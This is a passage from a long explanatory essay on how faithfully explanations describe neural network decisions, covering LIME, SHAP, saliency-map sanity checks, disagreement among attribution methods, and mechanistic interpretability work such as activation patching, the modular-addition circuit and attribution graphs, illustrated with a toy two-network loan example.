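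Soundness shouldn't be a condition for faithfulness. Barez and colleagues say it isn't a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly, but then call the four conditions jointly necessary. Their first statement is right. A report that the pneumonia network counted asthma as a good sign would faithfully describe terrible reasoning, and doctors especially need such reports. The letter telling the applicant from the penalised district about savings makes a respectable argument but misdescribes the decision, and a test that gave marks for soundness would reward that kind of rationalisation.

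An unsound explanation might still be faithful, although an example from Barez and colleagues seems to suggest otherwise. A model solving a geometry problem writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16 cm when it is really 13 cm, but later adds 13 to the other two sides, 5 and 12, and gets the correct perimeter of 30. The text is unsound because 16 is wrong, but it is unfaithful because the model didn't use 16 in the sum. If the model had used 16 and answered 33, the text would have contained the same mistake but might have accurately described how the model got its answer.

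Their test for relevance can miss a cause when two causes are each enough for an effect, a problem philosophers already know. For the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, either score is enough for approval, so lowering just one of them to 0.1 changes nothing. By this test neither score is relevant, although in network B the income score supplied the whole output. Barez and colleagues describe a similar "Hydra effect" in language models, in which a second route takes over when researchers block the first. They infer from such cases that the stated step was irrelevant, but the model may have used that step even though it had a backup.

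### Problems of measurement

Measuring the output instead of the decision helps with the backup problem, because lowering the income score to 0.1 moves network B's output from 0.8 to 0.7. Siegel and colleagues recommend something similar for language models. Earlier researchers had inserted a word into a question and, if the model's answer changed, checked whether its explanation mentioned the word. That test counts a word that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51%, but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%. Siegel and colleagues measure the whole shift in probability instead.

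They also noticed that an explanation could get a perfect score on the earlier test by repeating the entire question, since it would then mention every word that mattered. They instead measure the correlation between how much an inserted word shifts the probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. For the language model Llama 2 70B, explanations of answers to common-sense questions left out an influential word in 24% of cases, compared with 29% for a task about pairs of sentences, so they scored slightly better on the earlier test. But their correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs, because they tended to repeat much of the question and so mentioned inserted words whether or not those words had any influence.

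Any test that edits a network's input may produce an input unlike anything in its training data. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into sentences, such as "joyous" before "horses". Some incoherent sentences remained even after they used another model to filter them out. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about deleting or rewording steps in a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the step may have mattered, or the model may behave unpredictably on text it would never have written. *From Plausible to Actionable* mentions that even removing a comma can change a language model's output.

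Swapping internal values reduces this problem, because each value comes from a real input, but the combinations can still be impossible. If we take network A's calculation for the applicant with 0.3 for income and 0.8 for savings, and insert the surplus of 0.5 from the applicant with 0.8 and 0.3, the output is 1.3. No real applicant can score above 1. This result is easy to interpret because network A only adds the 0.5 to the 0.8. A large network may have later steps that only work for combinations of values that real inputs produce, and then a failed swap doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong.

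Even if every edited input were realistic, whether an explanation is sufficient could still depend on which inputs are considered. An explanation is sufficient, roughly, if other inputs that fit it lead to the same output. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) prove in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* that, unless all the inputs that fit an explanation have the same output, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

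For instance, suppose the lender tells the applicant with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 only that the income score was 0.5. If nobody who applies to this lender has a savings score of 0.6 or more, everyone with that income score is refused and the explanation is sufficient. If the lender starts advertising to retired people with large savings, the explanation is no longer sufficient, although neither it nor the network has changed. The theorem doesn't apply to the sufficient reasons that computer scientists prove, because these guarantee the same decision for every allowed input, but somebody still has to specify which inputs are allowed.

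For explanations in ordinary language, it is not obvious which inputs to compare. Nguyen and colleagues have the language model generate them. They give the model its own explanation, prompt it to write other inputs that the explanation would fit, and check whether it gives those inputs the same output. This should favour the model, since it writes the inputs itself, but they still found the explanations insufficient, and larger or more capable models did no better. If a model passed, its explanations would hold for the similar cases it generated, but a lender would still have to check whether real applicants resemble those cases.

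## Explanations built from inputs and outputs

The most popular methods for explaining individual decisions change a network's inputs, record the outputs and summarise the pattern in a few numbers. Most don't need the weights, so a lender or an auditor can apply them to almost any model. They can't distinguish network A from network B. At best, they describe how the output depends on the two scores, which is itself hard to do in two numbers.

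### A line fitted near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a complicated model near a single input. For the applicant with an income score of 0.8 and a savings score of 0.3, it works like this:

1. Perturb: the program invents applicants by changing the scores at random, say to (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9), with income first.
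2. Query: it runs the network on each of them and gets 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.
3. Weight: it gives each invented applicant the weight exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the real applicant and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 0.2, the weights are about 0.78, 0.61, 0.78 and less than a millionth.
4. Fit: it finds the linear formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors.

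For all three nearby applicants, the output equals the income score, so the fitted formula has a weight of 1 on income and 0 on savings. If a model has many inputs, LIME limits how many the formula may use, to keep it readable. It varies a text by deleting words and an image by greying out patches.

The result depends on the width. If applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of scores and the program weights them all equally, the best linear formula is about 0.17 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, which treats income and savings alike. It gives this applicant 0.72 instead of 0.8. It gives 0.62 to the applicant with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, so the formula would approve a loan that both networks refuse. Both fits are correct, but the narrow one describes the effect of small changes for this applicant, while the wide one describes the average trend over all applicants.

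The invented applicants are also random, so two runs of LIME on the same decision can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook this uncertainty.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important inputs they already knew. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews to use at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted this classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The classifier's predictions on the 60 extra photos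 are independent evidence that the explanations were right in this case.

### Dividing the output between two scores

A feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. One simple method multiplies each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Near this applicant, the output rises one for one with income and doesn't change with savings. Income therefore gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and savings get 0.3 × 0 = 0.

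Software usually computes gradients from the weights, but the result is the same for both networks. In network A, a small rise in savings increases the savings unit and lowers the surplus unit by the same amount, so the effects cancel.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the gains or costs of a joint effort. Babic and colleagues illustrate them with a shared taxi. If Alice calls the taxi, her ride costs $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob calls it, his ride costs $15 and Alice adds $5. Each pays the average of what they add in the two cases, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob.

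Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a method called SHAP on this idea. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. Here f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The factorials turn the sum into an average over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

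With a baseline of zero, adding income first raises the output from 0 to 0.8, and savings then add nothing. Adding savings first raises it to 0.3, and income then adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65 for income and (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15 for savings. The first order happens to match network B's steps, and the second matches network A's. The Shapley values therefore average the contributions from both computations, although each network performs only one of them.

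Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, a missing input gets nothing, and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much in every combination, that input's share doesn't fall. They also showed that a LIME-style fit gives the same values with suitable weights. For this applicant, the fit must give exactly 0 with both scores missing and 0.8 with both present. It comes as close as possible to 0.8 for income alone and 0.3 for savings alone, missing each by 0.15.

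But the proof takes the baseline as given, and SHAP normally uses an average over other people instead of zero. If applicants are again spread evenly over all combinations, the average output is 0.67, and the remaining 0.13 splits into about 0.20 for income and −0.07 for savings.

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.65 | 0.15 |
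| Shapley values, average applicant as baseline | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Weights of a line fitted to all applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row is correct by its own definition and is the same for networks A and B. Depending on the row it used, a lender could write that savings didn't matter, helped a little, hurt a little or mattered as much as income.

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's intuitions, using the same function as the loan networks. Participants read about three men who together won as many dollars as their highest score. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so they won five dollars, and the participants divided the credit among them. Their answers were much closer to the Shapley values, which are 3, 2 and 0, than to the results of other methods. But people may feel that the runner-up deserves something even if the prize would have been the same without him. The experiment supports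 SHAP as a way to share credit fairly, but it doesn't test how a network finds the maximum.

### Saliency maps and random weights

Software often displays an attribution for an image as a saliency map, a picture in which the pixels with the most credit stand out. A map that highlights a bird looks convincing when the network classifies the image as a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. Been Kim, one of the researchers, explains in the slides *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds* that if the predictions are random, the explanations should change.

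In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images, so a map of what they had learned should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

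Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Gradient times input still showed the outline of the bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Multiplying by the input puts the input's shape into the map, whatever the gradient is.

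Later work weakened the case against guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the task and the data. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed from those of a network with random weights.

Researchers still use the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier called HiT, found little similarity between the maps before and after the weights were randomized, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map may still be misleading. Gradient times input, for example, would change if someone scrambled the weights of network A, yet it gives savings zero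 credit even though the savings unit supplied 0.3 of the output.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a decision, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most counted it as a disagreement if the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

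Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the explanations often conflicted. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The two sets of Shapley values for the loan applicant give savings opposite signs because one compares the applicant with a person who has nothing and the other with an average applicant. But someone who doesn't know this will tend to choose the explanation that looks more plausible, having little else to go on.

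*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. This may reduce confusion for practitioners, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness if the methods all leave out the same facts about the network.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs rise and fall together, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose income and savings were always equal in the lender's records. A network that used only income would fit the records as well as one that used only savings, and retraining could replace one with the other. A ranking faithful to each network would have to change with the retraining, and a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of them. The only other option is to leave the two inputs unranked. As a partial remedy, the paper averages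 the attributions over many trained networks, which gives related inputs similar credit. The averages are more stable, but they may not describe the single network that refused the applicant.

### No better than guessing

An applicant may not care how the credit is divided and may only want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that common attribution methods can fail to show even this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the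 path from a baseline to the input.

Consider two networks whose only input is the income score. The first outputs the score itself. The second's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the score goes from 0 to 0.6, and above that it is 1.6 minus the score. Both networks output 0 at a score of 0 and 0.8 at a score of 0.8, so with a zero baseline any complete method attributes 0.8 to income in both when the score is 0.8. But if the applicant's score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the first network's output rises to 0.9 and the second's falls to 0.7.

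The proof works in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues keep a model's behavior near the input fixed and change it further away until the attribution has any value they like. A flexible enough class of models, such as reasonably large ReLU networks, therefore always contains a model that rises near the input and one that falls there, both with the same attribution. If a rule for reading attributions answers "rising" with a probability of at least 0.7 for every rising model, it also does so for some falling model, so in the worst case it does no better than guessing with a weighted coin.

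This describes the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to interpret. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the change in output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

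A lender could rule out the second network in the example by guaranteeing that a higher income never lowers the output. With that guarantee, nobody would need an attribution to know whether to raise or lower their income.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model on many altered inputs to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten pixels, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found, provided its output can't change too steeply. For the loan applicant, two runs show that raising savings to 0.4 leaves the output at 0.8, while raising income to 0.9 lifts it to 0.9. The Shapley value of 0.15 for savings might have encouraged the applicant to save.

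Such runs also offer some protection against deliberate deception. Krishna and colleagues note that attacks on LIME and SHAP can make a biased model's attributions look harmless.

### The charge of rationalization

Some critics think that surrogate models such as LIME's could not explain a network even if their results were stable and honest. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it as follows:

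1. The explanation is a model that does not compute the same function as the network.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So these explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

He quotes a 2021 article in which Babic and three co-authors called the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold", because these explanations give people the false impression that they understand the network better.

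Babic and colleagues renewed the charge in 2026 with the example of Steve, who is refused a loan and receives the weights of a linear model fitted to his case. Another applicant, Stacey, would receive different weights, because a straight line that matches a curve at one point won't match it everywhere. They regard this difference as a sign of rationalization, but it is weak evidence for that. LIME gives the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 a weight of 1 on income, and the applicant with the scores reversed a weight of 1 on savings. Both results correctly describe the effect of small changes, which differs between the two applicants.

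The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin poses a related dilemma. If an explanation is simple and matches the network perfectly, people could use it instead of the network, and if it doesn't match, it is wrong somewhere. The loan networks are an example of the first case. The rule "the output is the larger of the two scores" is simple and never wrong, so the lender could use it and delete both networks. But the rule wouldn't reveal which network had made last year's decisions. So even a surrogate to which the first two premises of the objection don't apply may not describe the network's steps.

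The dilemma also leaves out explanations that are exact within a limited range, such as "the output is the income score" for applicants with more income than savings. These explanations can't replace the network because they don't cover every applicant.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises for methods like LIME but rejects the third. He argues that scientists often gain understanding from idealized models, which are deliberately inaccurate. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It assumes that molecules take up almost no space and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, but learning the law still helps someone understand gases better.

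He finds three benefits of idealization in LIME. First, it simplifies the explanation to a linear formula that people can work out with pen and paper. Second, it shows what makes no difference by giving unimportant inputs a weight of zero, much as the ideal gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero. Third, it separates the patterns people care about, such as the effect of a small rise in income, from the countless others in the network.

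This is a good reply to the claim that a false model can never help anyone understand. LIME also has more of a causal basis than the "fool's gold" charge implies. It changes the inputs and records the network's outputs, so LIME's weights carry information about what the output depends on.

The comparison with the gas law is weaker because we know less about where LIME's formula stops holding. Fleisher himself says that scientists understand well the conditions under which the gas law holds. They also have a better equation, the van der Waals equation, which includes the interactions the law leaves out. For the loan applicant, LIME's zero for savings holds until the savings score passes 0.8, and we know this only because the networks are small enough to solve by hand. The fitted formula doesn't include that limit. LIME can estimate how well the formula matches the network on average across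 the invented applicants, but that average doesn't show where in the neighbourhood the errors are.

Engineers can look for where an explanation stops being true by running the network on more inputs. This takes seconds when the input is two scores, but thousands of pixels have far too many combinations to try, and the person reading the explanation often doesn't know where it fails.

Flagging also depends on the reader. A physics student knows that molecules attract one another and recognises the zero in the gas law as a deliberate falsehood. An applicant who reads "savings: 0" will probably take it literally and may conclude that no amount of savings would help.

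Fleisher concedes that existing methods may not be well supported in many of their uses, and mentions the disagreement between LIME and SHAP. He claims only that there is no reason in principle they must fail. That seems right if the aim is to understand which inputs matter, but the claim doesn't extend to the steps inside the network, because LIME provides no evidence about them.

### Checking explanations against the world

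*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends these methods as tools for science. Oh argues that an explanation need not be completely true if researchers state its limits and test the ideas it suggests against independent evidence.

Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Attributions for the best network highlighted nerve structures and two kinds of hormone-producing cell, but not the insulin-producing cells that most research had focused on. Guided by these explanations, the team measured the tissue and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass.

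The finding would stand even if the attributions had misdescribed the network, because it rests on distances in tissue. Post hoc methods are therefore valuable as a source of hypotheses, but a successful hypothesis is little evidence that the explanation was faithful. Oh admits that he relies on a single case and doesn't say how to measure whether an explanation's limits are good enough.

He also replies to Rudin that a simple, readable model is itself only an approximation of the world, so anyone who accepts its errors should be able to accept those of a surrogate. But the two kinds of error affect an applicant differently. If the lender decides by a readable rule, the rule may predict wrongly who will repay, but it still gives the exact reason for the refusal, whereas a surrogate can get that reason wrong too.

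Oh set a stricter limit on what scientists may infer in a later paper with Jin, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026). They argue that a model and its explanation, however reliable the model and however faithful the explanation, do not together justify a claim about how the world works.

Saliency maps of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. A test supported this finding: swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. The markers helped the networks classify images only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps did not distinguish a marker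 from a diseased lung, so researchers needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to judge whether the networks were using signs of disease.

Testing at new hospitals might not expose every such shortcut. If sick patients everywhere lay differently on the table, a network could rely on their position and pass every test. Even a network that used no shortcut and was always right might work differently from the thing it predicts. Suppose people with at least one high score do repay their loans, by drawing on savings first and covering the rest from income. Network A would resemble what they do, but network B would not. Both would predict equally well, but a faithful explanation of B would suggest that savings play no part when income is higher.

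Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world if other evidence backs them up, but can't establish them. Their argument applies to a lender who learns that income dominates the network's outputs and infers that income makes people repay, but not to an applicant who asks only what the network did.

### Models that need no surrogate

Rudin proposes using models that people can understand directly, such as short decision trees, lists of rules and linear formulas. According to Fleisher, she argues that these models are about as accurate as neural networks for many tasks, and that they are the better choice for those tasks. The loan decisions are one such task, since a list of three rules makes the same decisions as the networks.

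For other tasks, nobody has a simple model that works as well. Fleisher mentions image recognition and translation, where many developers see a clear advantage for neural networks. Babic and colleagues add that a simple model of equal quality may be very hard to find, and in some cases may not exist. Finding one is more likely when a few quantities capture most of what matters in the data, as the two scores do for the loans, but this is rarely true of raw text and images.

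Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even a linear formula can be too long to take in if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute significantly to a prediction. Kim warns that explanations from interpretable models can also mislead when new data differ from the training data. For example, if a recession put many high earners out of work, a rule that approves everyone with an income score of at least 0.6 would still correctly explain why an applicant got a loan, but meeting it would no longer be a good reason to expect repayment.

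## Explanations read from the network's internal computation

Someone who can open a network's file and rerun it can examine its steps directly instead of inferring them from inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the intermediate quantities that a network computes, then change them to see whether the output depends on them. They call the part of a network that carries out a task a circuit. This is quick for the loan networks, because it only requires checking whether one of the units holds the surplus of income over savings. It is harder for a language model, because nobody knows in advance which quantities to look for.

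### Finding a quantity and changing it

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that an internal value represents something. The value must carry information about the thing. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network perform worse. And it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the thing by inserting a value from another input. Network A's surplus unit meets all three conditions for the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3. It holds 0.5, the correct surplus. Setting it to zero turns the approval into a refusal, and replacing it with another applicant's 0.1 in the earlier swap made the network misrepresent the surplus.

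Activation patching applies this kind of swap to one part of a network after another, to find out where a piece of information is. Suppose a language model is completing a line of computer code and has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. Run the model on a line that opens with a double quote, and record the probability of each closing quote.
2. Run it on the same line with a single quote, and save the internal values.
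3. Run the first line again, but overwrite one internal value with the saved one and let the calculation finish.
4. Compare the probabilities with those from step 1, then repeat with other internal values.

If overwriting an internal value makes the model close a string with a single quote instead of a double quote, that value carried the type of quote and the model relied on it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a small language model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. When they shifted its internal values as if the string had opened with a single quote, the probability of a single closing quote rose steeply.

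Researchers also overwrite values with zero or with an average, which they call ablation, and the measured effect depends on which replacement they use. Setting network A's surplus unit to zero lowers the first applicant's output from 0.8 to 0.3, an effect of 0.5. If applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of scores, the unit's average is about 0.17, and inserting that lowers the output only to 0.47, an effect of 0.33.

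### A network that adds on a circle

One of the best-understood cases is a network that adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours: 100 + 30 is 130, which wraps round to 17. The training examples were 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised them and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too, so it must have learned a general method. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights:

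1. Turn each number into a position on a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine. At "frequency 14", each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn.
2. Combine the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, compute the cosine of the angle between *a* + *b* and *c*. It is 1 if *c* is correct.
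4. Do this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and add up the results.

The score of an answer is therefore roughly

score(*c*) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* runs over the five frequencies and αₖ is the weight of each.

One frequency would not be enough. For 100 + 30, frequency 14 gives a cosine of 1 for the correct answer, 17, and 0.998 for 25, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost one full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

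Nanda and colleagues then checked the method against the network. The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing all 433 with their formulas increased the network's error by only 3%, with no loss of accuracy. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while deleting everything except those five reduced it by 70%.

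That last result is good evidence that the network uses the method, but it also shows that the network doesn't follow it exactly. The deleted remainder had been making the answers slightly worse, so an explanation of the network's errors would have to include it.

Later work has revised step 2. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks use the method above, which they named the Clock, while others use one they named the Pizza. A Pizza network doesn't multiply sines and cosines. It adds the two positions as if they were arrows, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined trained networks that Zhong's group had published. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to the hidden units of one frequency lay almost entirely on a flat disc, as they did in the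 Pizza network. The paper concludes that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in training.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general method that covers both accounts. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the number that all the groups share. At frequency 14, for instance, the group for 100 + 30 includes 9, 17 and 25. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities even in an image generator that had learned to add from pictures.

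So the 2023 account passed demanding tests, and its final step has held up, but there was still a better description of the middle.

Nanda and colleagues call their own approach "post-hoc", whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi put mechanistic interpretability in a separate category. Its explanations are still post hoc in the ordinary sense, but this matters less than it does for a letter about savings, because anyone who doubts them can rerun the network to reproduce every intermediate value, then change those values to test the explanations' predictions. People choose the names for these values, such as "surplus" or "quote type", and a name can be wrong even when every value is right.

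### Attribution graphs

The adding network is unusual in that most of its hidden units work at a single frequency. In a language model, one unit often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept is spread over many units. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that this happens because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units. Researchers therefore look for components that are easier to interpret than single units before they trace the model's steps.

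Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at one particular token:

1. Train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's ordinary layers. Its units are called features, and training favours solutions in which few are active at once. Many features turn out to match something a person can name.
2. Put the transcoder in place of those layers. The result is called the replacement model.
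3. For the prompt under study, correct the replacement model's remaining errors and fix its attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between words) at the values it had in the original model. The output now matches exactly.
4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of each arrow is the activity of its source multiplied by the weight of the connection.
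5. Remove the nodes and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Change some features in the original model and check that the effects agree with the graph.

Even the reduced graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features and label the groups by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. Before the corrections in step 3, the largest replacement for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or found easy. The corrections close the gap for one prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

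The loan networks show how this could happen. A transcoder learns from a layer's inputs and outputs. If someone trained one on network B's hidden layer, it could learn network A's two units instead of B's own. Those units would reproduce the layer's output exactly and, over an even spread of applicants, be active as rarely as B's. For the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the graph would then show savings contributing 0.3, although they contributed nothing in network B.

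The check in step 6 might miss the mistake. If a researcher reduced the supposed surplus feature by subtracting 0.4 from what the layer passes on, network B's output would fall by 0.4, as the graph predicts. To expose the error, the researcher would have to swap the values of the hidden units themselves. For a deep model, an attribution graph still reveals far more than a surrogate fitted to the whole network, because it traces what passes from layer to layer. But within each layer, like a surrogate, it can match the output without showing how that output was computed.

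When Ameisen and colleagues ran such checks, the results mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

### Parallel routes and backups

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph has three main parallel routes. One leads from "Digital" to features for writing D first, another from "Analytics" to features for writing A second, and the third from "Group" to features for writing G last. All three feed into a group of features for writing "DAG". Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

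"DAG" is a single token, and the model didn't work through its letters in order, though a step-by-step account would probably say that it found the D, then the A, then the G. The graph is also incomplete. The word "National" has almost no influence in it, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which their method doesn't explain.

Parallel routes also make it hard to measure how much a component matters, because another may take over when a researcher removes it, as in the Hydra effect. Suppose an engineer rearranges network B so that its units work one after the other. The first unit copies the income score, the second computes how far the savings score exceeds the first unit's value, and the network outputs their sum. For an applicant with an income score of 0.8 and a savings score of 0.7, the first unit gives 0.8 and the second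 gives 0.

If a researcher sets the first unit to zero, the second unit rises from 0 to 0.7 because savings exceed zero by that amount. The output is then 0.7, and the lender still approves the loan. Removing the first unit lowered the output by only 0.1, although that unit had supplied all of the original 0.8. The researcher can measure its full contribution by setting it to zero while holding the second unit at its original value of 0, which lowers the output to 0.

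An applicant who asks what produced the 0.8 needs the second measurement. The first measurement shows what would have happened without the unit, which is more useful to an engineer who wants to disable it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition that removing information must hurt performance could also give the wrong result here, because the network used the first unit but makes the same decision without it.

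### Whether there is one explanation to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think every network that has learned to generalise contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour, made up of the quantities the network has learned and the computations it performs on them. They call this the ur-explanation and hold that it is unique. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer, not just at the output.

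Their argument adapts a well-known one from the philosophy of science, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true:

1. Trained networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal structures didn't correspond to structures in the world.
2. If a researcher's explanation predicts a network's internal values at every layer, and those values also respond to interventions as representations should, it would be another miracle if the explanation were badly wrong.
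3. So a successful explanation probably comes close to the network's own.

This is a fair argument for taking successful explanations seriously, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can succeed, since a second might predict the same values equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have and how precise they need it to be.

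Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of this network that still computed XOR when everything else was removed. On average, each part had 535.8 consistent readings as a series of logical steps such as AND and OR.

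They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 placements with perfect scores on the swap test, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of readings, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

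These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so many labels will fit a unit's values. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. For language models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that just rewording the prompts can substantially change the circuit a researcher finds.

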